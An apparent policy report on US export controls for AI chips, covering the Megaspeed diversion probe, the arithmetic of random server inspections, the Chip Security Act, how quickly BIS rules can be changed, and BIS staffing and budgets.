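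According to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026), the Commerce Department opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month. BIS carried out a voluntary check at the company on June 24, 2025, according to the Singapore Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). The ministry doesn't give the result of the check.

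Singapore's police separately investigated whether companies had falsely declared where servers were going. In February 2026 they concluded that they had too little evidence of such offenses by Megaspeed's former chief executive, but found that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information about her role. They are still investigating the company and six other people. The police sought records from Super Micro to learn where the servers went after Malaysia. They say that Super Micro gave limited cooperation and that repeated requests to the American authorities produced little more. Malaysia is now investigating too, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*.

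In November 2026 the US Justice Department confirmed that it was leading a criminal investigation. It promised to pursue "any criminal conduct that may have occurred" but did not allege that any had. A week later BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List. BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not assert that diversion had taken place, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). Megaspeed says it takes its obligations seriously and has hired an American law firm to count every chip it owns. Officials have not said in these statements where the 50,000 chips are, or confirmed that they are missing.

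### What 300 random servers can show

If BIS chooses servers to inspect at random from everything exported, it learns something about all exported servers from each visit, whereas inspecting Megaspeed only gives it information about Megaspeed.

Suppose inspectors look for 300 randomly chosen servers and find every one. If a share p of all servers were missing, the chance of finding all 300 would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is 4.9% for p = 1% and lower for any larger p. BIS could therefore say with 95% confidence that less than about 1% of servers are missing. In general, when inspectors find every server they look for, the 95% upper limit on the missing share is roughly 3 divided by the number of servers checked.

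If six of the 300 were missing, the best estimate would be 2%, with a 95% range of about 0.7% to 4.3%. Even if none were missing, a good deal of smuggling could go undetected, because the upper limit would still be about 1%. For 100,000 eight-chip servers, that is 1,000 servers, or 8,000 chips. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 checks with none missing.

The calculation assumes that inspectors always notice when a server is missing. If dummies fool them half the time, the limit doubles to about 2%, and if dummies fool them every time, a clean result provides no evidence that servers are where they should be. The calculation also covers only servers on the list from which BIS draws its sample. Servers that passed through several resellers are the most likely to be absent from that list and probably the most likely to be in China. The International Atomic Energy Agency had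 a similar problem in Iraq, where it concentrated on facility-based inspections and missed a secret weapons program.

### Why 300 servers may count as only ten

To check 300 servers, inspectors would more likely visit ten data centers and check 30 servers at each than travel to 300 sites. But a smuggler who sets up a front company may divert everything the company buys, so the servers at a site could be all present or all missing. In that case, inspectors would learn almost as much from the first server at a site as from all 30.

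Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of servers checked per site and ρ (rho) measures how alike servers at the same site are, from 0 to 1. The table gives the results for ten sites with 30 servers checked at each and none missing. It assumes that BIS picks sites at random, with each site's chance of selection proportional to its size.

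| Likeness within a site (ρ) | Effective sample | Upper limit on missing share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no clustering) | 300 | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 77 | 3.8% |
| 0.5 | 19 | 14% |
| 1 (all present or all missing) | 10 | 26% |

If the Super Micro allegations are typical, the bottom row is closer to the truth than the top. Checking three servers at each of 100 sites would then be much better, because it gives a limit of about 3% even if every site has either all of its chips or none of them, but it takes 100 trips. Return requests avoid this problem, since a courier can collect 300 chips from 300 sites as easily as from ten. Delay checks could cover every connected chip, though BIS would still have to investigate the ones that didn't respond.

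BIS can't estimate a national rate by checking only suspicious buyers, however many it checks. Suppose it checks the 500 most suspicious of 10,000 buyers and 125 don't pass, roughly the rate in its actual end-use checks. If the other 9,500 are all honest, the national rate is 1.25%. If a tenth of them are diverting chips, it is nearly 11%. BIS couldn't tell from the 500 checks which rate is right.

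BIS can estimate the national failure rate by continuing to check suspicious buyers and adding a random sample of everyone else. If suspicious buyers are 5% of the total, and 25% of them fail compared with 1% of the rest, the national rate is 0.05 × 25% + 0.95 × 1%, or 2.2%. BIS would have to use some visits on companies that look innocent, which is hard to justify to investigators with a backlog of leads.

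### Hiring private auditors

BIS has few officers abroad, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest it accredit private auditors to do much of this work. No such system exists yet. Auditors could trace documents, visit data centers, direct video tours and choose chips to be sent back. If exporters or buyers paid for the audits, BIS could accredit more auditors as the trade grew, without waiting for Congress to fund more officials.

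Private firms already carry out checks without accreditation. The 86,000 figure for Megaspeed came from Nvidia, which had sold it chips, and the new count will come from a law firm that Megaspeed hired. Epoch AI also quotes a report of a broker's $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company, an order large enough to trigger a mandatory inspection by Nvidia. Epoch AI counts the order's 2,400 chips among the alleged smuggling cases. With accreditation, BIS could at least set a standard for such inspections and insist on seeing the results.

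An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason not to find problems. BIS could weaken that incentive by assigning auditors itself, paying them from a common fund and reinspecting some of their sites at random. If an auditor had wrongly passed 20 sites and BIS rechecked one site in ten, it would have an 88% chance of rechecking at least one of those 20 (1 − 0.9²⁰). The recheck would still have to find the problem.

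Forged records are harder for private auditors to deal with, because they start from the data center's own inventory and have neither intelligence reports nor the power to make a supplier hand over documents. Even Singapore's police struggled to get records from Super Micro. BIS could give auditors access to export filings, as Avellar and Grunewald propose, but servers shipped from Taiwan have none. Private auditors therefore seem best suited to routine random checks, which require many competent visits, while BIS's own agents check suspicious buyers.

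### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would make the Commerce Department require a way to verify where exported advanced AI chips are. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026.

That month the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, recalled the private reaction of Nvidia's representatives as "yeah, of course we can do this". According to the article, they put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request for comment. The H100 prototype is also evidence against the claim that delay checks are infeasible,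 but it doesn't show that they would work on hundreds of thousands of chips whose owners may want to defeat them.

The highest estimate for running the landmark servers is $12.5 million a year, the price of only 500 H100s at $25,000 each, so cost is a weak objection to the technology itself. The estimate excludes following up on slow or missing answers, which could cost more than the servers.

Some may object to location checks on privacy grounds, because a foreign company would have to let an American company or agency know where its chips are and when they are running. A delay check reveals only a rough distance and nothing about the calculations on the chip, but some customers, such as governments, may consider even that too much. Another objection is security, because any software that answers messages from outside gives hackers something to attack. Avellar and Grunewald would limit the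 damage by giving the location software only a narrow connection to the rest of the chip. Buyers who don't trust that the connection is narrow may prefer a chip from another country.

The bill does not require delay checks. The March text, which later negotiators could change, let Commerce choose among several mechanisms, including on-site audits, and gave it up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman (2026), a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, notes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the text specifies "periodic" audits, not random or short-notice ones. This matters because a company that knows when inspectors are coming has time to fill its racks, and the arithmetic above works only if Commerce chooses the sites at random.

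On December 8, 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defense bill. The bill contains new requirements for businesses to track their chips, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). It also includes the Chip Security Act, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026). The act was not yet law then, but the House could vote on the defense bill within days.

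## Changing the rules quickly

The Chip Security Act has been before Congress for 19 months, whereas BIS can stop one company's shipments in a day by sending a letter. BIS has four other instruments, which are slower than a letter but usually faster than an act of Congress. Nearly all of BIS's powers come from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA).

| Instrument | Legal basis | Who must agree | Rough time | Whom it binds |
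|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is-informed letter | Part 744 of the EAR | A senior BIS official | Days | The company that receives it |
| Published guidance | BIS's role as interpreter of the EAR | BIS | Days to weeks | Nobody new, since it only explains existing duties |
| Temporary denial order | Section 766.24 of the EAR | Commerce's assistant secretary for export enforcement | Days to weeks | The named party, and anyone dealing with it in goods under the EAR |
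| Entity List addition | Section 744.11 of the EAR | A majority of a committee of several departments | Weeks to months | Anyone supplying the named organization with goods under the EAR |
| Interim final rule | ECRA | Commerce by law, but in practice other departments and the White House too | Months to more than a year | Everyone |
| Statute | Congress's power over foreign commerce | Both houses and the president | A year or more | Everyone, including BIS |

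The times leave out the months that analysts may need to find the evasion in the first place.

### From a letter to an act of Congress

In an is-informed letter, BIS tells a named company that certain exports now need a license because the goods are too likely to end up in a forbidden use. The first American restriction on Nvidia's A100 and H100 was such a letter, dated August 26, 2022, six weeks before the October rule. A competitor with a similar chip can keep selling it until it gets its own letter. BIS doesn't publish the letters, so a reseller in Singapore may not know that anything has changed, and officials can withdraw a letter without public notice.

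Guidance is public, but it can't create a license requirement. If BIS interprets a regulation more broadly than its text supports, a company can ignore the guidance and dispute the interpretation later, in court if necessary.

With a temporary denial order, BIS can cut a company off from all goods under the EAR for up to 180 days without a hearing first, and it can ask for renewals. This suits cases where a reseller is about to ship a large stock of servers. However, BIS must show that the order is needed to prevent an imminent violation, and few investigators have that evidence before the goods leave the warehouse.

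A company stays on the Entity List until it is removed. According to Bot Mutiny, the End-User Review Committee makes these decisions, and its members come from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, Treasury. The committee can add a company by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one. When BIS listed Megaspeed and the six other companies in November 2026, it required a license for every item subject to the EAR and set a presumption of denial. However, a listing applies to a named company, so the owners can get around it by registering another one.

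A statute is the only one of the six that BIS can't undo. That makes it attractive to members of Congress who distrust the administration, but a performance threshold written into law may be out of date by the next generation of chips. A statute can also settle doubts about what BIS may regulate. Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee in *AI and the American Dream* that the proposed Remote Access Security Act would do so for rented computing power. Feith is a fellow at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, and favors tight controls.

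### Three days on paper, a year in practice

The Administrative Procedure Act requires most federal agencies to publish a proposed regulation, invite comments, answer them and then wait at least 30 days before the regulation takes effect. Section 1762 of ECRA exempts export controls from these steps. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) invokes the exemption and adds that BIS need not analyze the effects on small businesses either. ECRA also rules out the usual way of challenging a regulation in court.

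BIS can therefore issue an interim final rule, which takes effect on publication, and invite comments afterward. Other agencies often use such rules for emergencies, but BIS uses them routinely. It filed the remote-access rule on Monday, November 16, 2026, and the rule was in force that Thursday.

The months of delay come before a rule is filed. Officials have to find a test that covers the chips or customers they're worried about without covering too many others, then write it into regulations full of cross-references. The remote-access rule is 132 pages long (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Other departments argue over the draft. An executive order also requires White House review of any rule officials consider significant, and ECRA doesn't exempt BIS from that review.

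Gregory Allen, a researcher at CSIS, told a House panel in April 2025 that officials "generally have legal means" to impose the controls they want. He blamed disagreement between departments. Some want to impose controls without warning and others want no controls, so they compromise on controls that China can see coming, which he considers the worst option. Export Compliance Daily's *US Should Make Better Use of Chip Export Control Authorities* (2025) reports his example of the controls on high-bandwidth memory, which the administration signaled in July 2024 but didn't issue until December. Huawei used the time, he said, to build a stockpile that would last for years.

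Four cases show how long the whole process can take.

| Gap | Known by | Decision | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800 and H800 | December 2022 | October 17, 2023 | Within a week for Nvidia's main chips, November 17 for everyone else |
| H20 | November 2023 | April 9, 2025 | Immediate, then reversed in July 2025 |
| Subsidiaries of listed companies | Long before 2025 | September 2025 | Immediate, then suspended from November 10, 2025, until at least January 10, 2027 |
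| Remote access | January 2025 at the latest | November 16, 2026 | November 19, 2026, with 90 days' grace for existing data centers |

### The A800 and H800

The October 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed of its links to other chips. According to *DeepSeek*, Allen's (2025) written testimony for the same hearing, officials knew the rule would block the A100 and H100, and they assumed Chinese buyers would have to fall back on the V100, a much weaker chip from 2017. They expected Nvidia to need the usual several years to design a chip that exceeded only one of the limits.

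Nvidia needed only weeks because it modified an existing chip. Its chips contain fuses that let the company switch off parts with manufacturing defects. Nvidia blew fuses on finished A100s to slow their links to just below the limit, left their processing power unchanged and sold them as the A800. The H800 followed in 2023.

Former officials told Allen that the government understood by December 2022 that these sales would defeat the policy. On July 28, 2023, the leaders of a House committee urged the commerce secretary in a letter to tighten the rules (House Select Committee on the CCP, *Administration must strengthen export controls*, 2023). BIS released the new rule on October 17, ten months after officials had recognized the problem. The rule was due to take effect a month later, but on October 23 the government told Nvidia that the requirements applied immediately to its most powerful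 data center chips, which took away the last month Chinese buyers would have had to stock up.

By then the A800 had been on sale for about 11 months and the H800 for nearly seven, according to *The H20 Problem* by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on H800s.

Drafting the new rule explains part of the ten months, because BIS had to replace the test based on link speed and devise a new measure, performance density. But BIS had stopped exports of the A100 and H100 by letter in August 2022, and it could have tried a letter for the A800 while it worked on the rule.

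### The H20 letter

The H20 was publicly known by November 2023, when the trade press described it, weeks after the rule it was designed to satisfy. It could be exported to China without a license for another 17 months, until the government told Nvidia on April 9, 2025, that it needed one. Nvidia told investors six days later.

The letter also covered any other Nvidia chip that matched the H20's memory speed, link speed or a combination of the two. It took effect immediately and let officials restrict one company's chips using criteria that aren't in entry 3A090.

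In July 2025 the administration reversed itself and allowed H20 sales, and in December it agreed to sales of the more powerful H200. Feith reports that China had received no H200s as of April 2026, possibly because of resistance in Beijing.

The delay hurt honest companies as well as the policy. Nvidia had kept building H20s, and because of the letter it took a $4.5 billion charge on inventory and purchase commitments.

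### What a month costs

The cost of a delay in chips is roughly the monthly flow multiplied by the number of months:

cost of delay = chips per month × months of delay

Suppose, as an unofficial working estimate, that Chinese buyers had imported H20s equal to about 220,000 H100s before the April 2025 letter. An H20 has about 0.15 of an H100's TPP (2,368 ÷ 15,840), so the estimate implies around 1.5 million H20s. If deliveries ran for 14 months, starting in February 2024, buyers received about 15,700 H100-equivalents a month (220,000 ÷ 14), some 20 times the 800-chip Malaysian order described earlier.

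A letter six months earlier would have kept out about 94,000 H100-equivalents on these assumptions, and one sent 12 months earlier about 189,000.

The weakest assumption is that chips flow in at a steady rate. Buyers order more when they expect a ban, so the most chips probably arrive in the last months before it. If the flow doubled for the final three months, those months brought in about 78,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 47,000 at a steady rate. Hinting at a coming control can therefore let in more chips than an equally long delay without hints.

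The choice of unit matters even more, because TPP ignores memory speed, and the H20's memory is about 1.2 times as fast as the H100's. Measured by memory speed, 1.5 million H20s are equivalent to about 1.8 million H100s, eight times as many as when measured by TPP. The true value is between the two and depends on how much of the work is training.

Both figures also overstate the net effect of the delay, because they don't subtract the smuggled H100s or Huawei chips that some buyers would have obtained if they couldn't get H20s.

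We have only an upper limit, in dollars, for sales of the A800 and H800. Allen puts Nvidia's sales to China at more than $9 billion from the end of October 2022 to the end of October 2023, or about $750 million a month. Ten months at that rate comes to about $7.5 billion. That total includes gaming cards and everything else Nvidia sold in China, so A800 and H800 sales were lower, though Allen believes Nvidia sold an enormous number of them.

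### The affiliates rule

Until September 2025, when BIS added a company to the Entity List, the company's subsidiaries could keep buying unless BIS listed them too. That month, BIS issued an interim final rule that automatically extended the restrictions to any foreign company at least 50% owned by a listed one. A front company whose owners were independent on paper would still have escaped the restrictions.

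The rule was in force for about six weeks. China threatened retaliation, and the two governments reached a trade truce. Under the truce, the United States suspended the rule for a year and China suspended new controls on rare earths, metals that American manufacturers need. The US suspension was due to end on November 9, 2026, but four days earlier BIS filed a notice extending it to January 10, 2027.

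China responded by extending its own suspension by two months as well. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reports that the extension starts November 10 and that Beijing tied it to the latest round of trade talks. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) likewise treats BIS's extension as part of the truce.

BIS had written the rule, published it and put it into effect. The president's negotiators then traded it away, at least for a time, for rare earths, which they wanted more. More investigators or better software would not have changed that. Whether the trade was worthwhile depends on how much the rare earths were worth and how much listed companies have since bought through subsidiaries. Nobody has published a good figure for those purchases.

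The suspension is also awkward for exporters. Their compliance departments have to prepare to check the owners of every foreign customer from January 11, but may learn only a few days beforehand that the checks aren't required.

### Remote access and the AI Diffusion Rule

BIS decided in January 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's alert, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The policy did little harm while AI chips were not controlled, but after controls began in October 2022, it allowed remote access to them.

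On January 15, 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers. Close allies could buy advanced AI chips fairly freely, most other countries faced caps, and countries under an arms embargo remained barred from buying them. The rule also controlled the weights of some AI models (the numbers a model learns in training) and restricted remote access.

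Chip companies and governments in the middle tier objected. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that BIS would not enforce the rule and would replace it. The replacement came 18 months later. By late August 2026 a small group of officials had been working on a replacement for some weeks, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China's Remote Access*. If they started from nothing, drafting took only about a fifth of the 18 months.

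Under the rule of November 19, 2026, officials will review license applications case by case for data centers that supply Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP. Morrison Foerster notes that the license requirement still applies to the chips after they are sold. If a data center buys them for local customers and later rents them to a Chinese company above the threshold, the change of use needs a license, even if the current holder had no part in the original sale. Building the chips into foreign-made equipment does not remove the requirement.

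Data centers that were already renting to Chinese companies on that scale have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". Their chips are already abroad, so BIS can't stop them at a border and is instead threatening to withhold the next generation. That should worry a company that plans to keep growing, but it should have little effect on one set up to serve a single Chinese customer.

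The rule's other main part requires licenses for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries, but smugglers can respond by moving to a sixth. To address this, the rule lets the commerce secretary designate more countries after consulting either the secretary of state or the national security adviser. Officials who see large numbers of chips entering a new transshipment point can then add it without negotiating another 132-page document.

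The Bureau of Industry and Security warns in the rule's introduction that governments tolerating evasion may face import restrictions or a lower status under American export controls. The State Department can use these threats in negotiations, but carrying one out against Singapore or Brazil would be a major diplomatic decision and probably a slow one.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in its press release that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote its regulation, which is an odd thing for an agency to announce. The Treasury runs financial sanctions and has many lawyers who can trace ownership, so it may have had people to spare. The White House may also have lost patience with BIS, which members of both parties had been attacking since the spring. Either way, BIS must now answer exporters' questions about a rule that other officials wrote and decide the resulting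 license applications.

### When the work is finished and nobody issues it

More staff can fix delays caused by understaffing, but not those caused by political obstacles. One way to tell the two apart is to check whether the work was done. An understaffed agency leaves files unread and rules undrafted, while a political obstacle holds up documents that are already finished.

The Entity List in 2026 is a clear example of the second kind. In a letter to the Commerce Department that July, Warren (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote that BIS had added nobody since October 9, 2025. It had added 465 entries in 2023. At that rate, the gap of more than nine months would have produced about 370 additions, although many of the 2023 listings concerned Russia's war and not chips. (Elsewhere the letter refers to four additions in 2026, apparently confusing them with BIS's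 four regulatory notices that year.)

Reuters' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* reports, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the committee kept approving additions to the list in 2025, including DeepSeek and the memory chipmaker CXMT. The administration had not yet published the listings of more than 100 companies, to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. According to the version of the story in Malay Mail (2026), the list had gone its longest stretch without an update in over a decade, and some of the waiting companies had supplied Russian drones recovered in Poland.

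The Commerce Department had lost about a fifth of its staff by then, but publishing names that a committee has already approved takes very few people. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* (Allen and Goldston, 2025) reports that Commerce added 140 companies to the Entity List on a single day in December 2024.

Feith reports that BIS used is-informed letters in the meantime to restrict dealings with one Chinese chip factory. Letters avoid the publicity of a listing, which may be why officials chose them. But any supplier that didn't receive one could keep dealing with the factory.

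An administration may reasonably withhold a restriction during trade talks if it judges that calm relations or a supply of rare earths is worth more than 100 listings. But each month of delay does harm of the kind calculated above, and nobody outside the government can work out how much if the names stay secret.

### The subsidiaries abroad

The dispute over Chinese-owned companies in Southeast Asia is harder to classify. The license requirement for buyers with a Chinese parent dates from November 2023, but the AI Diffusion Rule moved it to a different section of the regulations. When officials announced in May 2025 that they wouldn't enforce the Diffusion Rule, exporters had to guess whether the older requirement still applied.

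Some apparently guessed that it had. An anonymous memo titled "The floodgates have quietly opened" began circulating in Washington on May 29, 2026. It alleged that nothing now stopped Chinese companies from buying the best American chips through subsidiaries abroad. Two days later, on a Sunday, BIS published guidance stating that such sales still required a license.

BIS maintains that the requirement never lapsed. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that some officials privately disagreed. Feith told senators that the change "appears to have created a gap" through which subsidiaries in Malaysia and Singapore could buy servers full of Blackwells, Nvidia's newer chips. Tech Times says the doubt lasted nearly 18 months, but the period from May 2025 to May 2026 is little more than 12 months.

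If BIS is right about the law, the sellers broke it and prosecutors can pursue them, although a defendant would certainly point to a year of official silence. If the officials who disagreed are right, the sales were legal and the chips are gone.

The fix took two days once the memo had caused alarm, so a shortage of staff can't explain much of the wait. Officials could have published the same guidance in May 2025, on the day they dropped the Diffusion Rule. They may have overlooked the problem, or noticed it and preferred not to act, but it isn't clear which from public accounts. In either case, officials should list every older requirement that a rule absorbed before they suspend it.

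At the same hearing in June 2026, Feith warned of another possible gap, which let Chinese companies order advanced chips from factories such as TSMC. The November rule narrowed it five months later.

### The case for going slower

Some experts think BIS already changes its rules too often. Cinelli (2024), an export control lawyer, told a congressional advisory commission that American export laws had not produced "consistent or reliable outcomes for industry" and had raised costs for companies and government. Her case study was the chip rules of October 2022, October 2023 and April 2024. After each revision, companies must reclassify products and question customers again. The largest companies can afford this more easily than a small distributor can.

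Haste also produces mistakes. BIS had to correct the October 2023 rules in March 2024, according to Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Corrections Rule* (2024). The confusion over subsidiaries is a better example, because the announcement that caused it took effect before anyone had written the replacement. If there had been a proposal and a comment period, an exporter's lawyer would probably have asked about the missing requirement within a week.

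However, BIS could correct the October 2023 rules five months later, but no one could recover the A800s sold in the ten months before those rules. BIS also takes public comments on an interim final rule, though only after issuing it. It is accepting comments on the remote-access rule until January 19, 2027, and exporters with goods already in transit had 30 days to complete delivery, subject to conditions. The weakness is that BIS can take a long time to consider the comments. In November 2026, more than a year after publishing the affiliates rule, it said it had not considered the comments it had received on that rule and promised to do so in a future rulemaking.

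The most serious reason to wait is to get allies' consent. If only the United States restricts a product, foreign companies can sell China the equivalent, as Representative Zoe Lofgren of California argued at the April 2025 hearing. Washington can use the foreign direct product rule to stop some of those sales, but Allen told her panel that this would impose on allies and might push them to design American parts out of their products. Wolf, a former senior Commerce official, wants allied governments to adopt the legal powers they need to act together, which can take years.

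This argument is much stronger for chipmaking machines than for AI chips. Dutch and Japanese companies make machines that China can buy in place of American ones. The leading AI chips are American designs, and companies in allied countries have less to sell in their place. BIS can therefore restrict AI chips first and negotiate with allies afterward.

BIS can also act quickly without rushing the rule by sending a letter immediately and writing the rule afterward, as it did in 2022. This works when one or two companies sell the product, as with the A800 and the H20. It wouldn't have worked for remote access, because BIS would have had to write to every data center that rents out chips, and it doesn't know all of them.

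## The staff, money and systems an export control agency needs

BIS needs investigators to find those data centers, and engineers and lawyers to write a workable rule after it sends a letter. Congress decides how many of them BIS can pay, usually without a good estimate of how many the work requires. BIS has no such estimate either, and GAO found in a 2025 audit that the agency had last planned its whole workforce in 2016.

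### Where the new positions went

BIS's funding roughly doubled between fiscal 2013 and fiscal 2024 (a rise of about half after inflation), and its funded positions grew from 403 to 585. More than half of the new positions went to the communications networks office, which doesn't handle chip exports.

| Part of BIS | 2013 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export Administration (licenses and rules) | 217 | 218 | +1 |
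| Export Enforcement | 171 | 247 | +76 |
| Communications supply chain office | 0 | 104 | +104 |
| Other management | 15 | 16 | +1 |

From 2013 to 2023, the number of license applications BIS processed rose by 53%, from 24,782 to 37,943, and additions to the Entity List rose from 185 to 465. Export Administration, which handles the applications, gained one position. Enforcement staffing kept up better, growing almost as fast as the number of end-use checks, which rose by 46%. BIS did about six checks per enforcement position in both 2013 and 2023.

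The 2016 plan estimated how often each task came up and how long it took. Officials meant it to guide budgets from 2018 to 2022, but GAO found no mention of it in any budget request after 2017, and BIS said the people who had worked on it had left. Commerce staff wrote another assessment in March 2024 but did not give GAO the model behind its numbers. BIS officials also told GAO that they often cut their requests substantially to fit spending caps, so the requests Congress sees may be well below what officials think they need.

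### From tasks to people

A workload model turns a list of tasks into a number of staff:

staff needed = (number of tasks × hours per task) ÷ working hours per person

GAO's audit gives the number of tasks but not the hours, so the hours here are assumed. Suppose a reviewer has 1,500 working hours a year after leave, training and meetings. A routine application takes two hours, and a difficult one takes 20, perhaps because the buyer's owners are unclear or an engineer has to work out a chip's performance. If one application in ten is difficult, the average time is 3.8 hours (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 20). If one in five is difficult, the average is 5.6 hours.

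| Year | Applications processed | Reviewers needed if 10% are difficult | Reviewers needed if 20% are difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 24,782 | 63 | 93 |
| 2023 | 37,943 | 96 | 142 |
| 2025 | 30,500 | 77 | 114 |

Assuming 10% of cases were difficult in both years, BIS needed 33 more reviewers in 2023 than in 2013. Companies asked for fewer rulings on how to classify their products, which would have freed about four people.

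Staffing needs depend more on the mix of cases than on the total. BIS processed a fifth fewer applications in 2025 than in 2023, but if the share of difficult cases had doubled, it would have needed 18 more reviewers. Chip controls probably increase that share. CSIS reports that BIS expected the October 2022 rules to bring at least 1,600 more applications a year. At 20 hours each, those would occupy 21 people.

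An agency with exactly the number of reviewers in the table would still have long delays, because applications arrive unevenly and reviewers can't use spare hours from a quiet week to handle applications that arrive later. In the simplest queueing model, with one reviewer, the average wait is proportional to u ÷ (1 − u), where u is the share of the reviewer's time that incoming work fills. Raising u from 80% to 95% increases this ratio from 4 to 19, so the wait grows nearly fivefold. If an office that is 80% busy loses a fifth of its staff, it becomes 100% busy, and its queue keeps growing until fewer applications arrive or reviewers work faster.

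The same method works for end-use checks. The two-agent teams described earlier spend only about three agent-hours on each check during a week abroad, but someone also has to choose the target, prepare the visit, travel and write the report. At an assumed total of 20 hours per check, the 1,509 checks of 2023 would have taken about 20 people. A random sample of 100 data centers, at a generous 60 hours each, would take four more, so staffing is a poor reason not to have one.

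A staffing model that only counts tasks can also mislead. BIS licenses firearms as well as chips, and such a model gives a shop with a case of hunting rifles the same weight as a data center with 10,000 H100s. GAO recommends that agencies account for risk in their staffing models for this reason.

### Why there are three averages for license times

BIS took an average of 38 days to process an application in fiscal 2023. For 2025, Warren puts the average at 62 days. The Semiconductor Industry Association puts it at 76, according to *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, an April 2026 Bloomberg investigation republished by Transport Topics.

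The two figures for 2025 measure different things. Warren's figure covers applications from all industries, including firearms and oil equipment. The association's figure comes from its members and covers chip exports to allies such as Canada and Japan in the first half of the year. A person familiar with BIS told Bloomberg that chips for allied countries need a license only if they could be used in missiles or the buyer is on a blacklist. If so, the 76-day figure covers unusually difficult cases. The first half of 2025 also included a period when, according to Bloomberg's sources and an internal document, licensing officers had instructions to stop processing applications.

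Both averages may understate the delays, because such averages usually count only finished applications and leave out any that BIS is still holding. Warren cites reports that some applications have waited indefinitely, although the rules require BIS to resolve an application or refer it to the president within 90 days.

Multiplying the number of applications BIS processed per day by the average number of days each one took gives a rough estimate of the backlog. It was about 4,000 pending applications in 2023 (37,943 ÷ 365 × 38) and about 5,200 in 2025 (30,500 ÷ 365 × 62). The backlog apparently grew by almost a third while BIS was finishing fewer applications.

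The person familiar with BIS attributed the lower output partly to a 15% drop in applications and partly to a 43-day government shutdown. The drop in applications explains a good part of the fall, but not all of it. The shutdown can't explain the figure of 30,500, which comes from the annual report for fiscal 2025, because it began on October 1, 2025, the day after that fiscal year ended.

### Who left

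BIS had filled 533 of its 585 positions at the end of fiscal 2024. Its head count has since dropped by 101, or 19%, according to federal personnel data that Bloomberg cites.

Bloomberg's reporters also used LinkedIn profiles, the agency's website and interviews to trace individual departures from Export Administration. Nearly a fifth of its 218 employees had left, including at least 15 licensing officers and the director responsible for chip licenses. Ten of its 12 most senior posts had changed hands since the start of 2025, and some had been held by three people. The office that worked with allies on export controls had no staff.

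BIS lost people who knew how its rules fit together, even if many of those who left were, as the person familiar with the agency described them, disgruntled employees who didn't want to change how they worked. At least nine of the departing senior officials had worked there for a decade or more, under presidents of both parties. An experienced rule writer might have foreseen the year of doubt over Chinese subsidiaries, though nobody has shown that the departures caused it.

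BIS aimed to add 100 staff by July 2026. New licensing officers would still need time to learn the work, and the experienced colleagues training them would have less time for applications.

### The $450 million request

BIS had a budget of $235 million for fiscal 2026. For fiscal 2027, which began in October, the administration asked for $450 million and 1,077 positions.

Most of the increase would go to enforcement. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler (2026), the under secretary who runs BIS, told a House committee that the enforcement budget would rise from $122 million to $301 million. Enforcement positions would rise from 299 to 669, and the number of enforcement officials stationed overseas from 25 to 65. If the 40 new overseas officers spent half their time on end-use checks and each check took 20 hours, they could do 1,500 more checks a year, about as many as the whole agency did in 2023.

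The 370 new enforcement positions appear to fall into three groups. Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026) lists 290 agents and 23 support specialists, at a cost of nearly $152 million. *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*, an alert from the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, lists another 57 people to generate leads and prosecute cases.

Committees in both chambers have backed most or all of the money, but Congress has not appropriated it. The previous year's request shows why it is risky to count on committee figures.

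| Fiscal year | Request | House committee | Senate committee | Enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $303 million | $303 million | $211 million | $235 million |
| 2027 | $450 million | $450 million | $414 million | Not yet |

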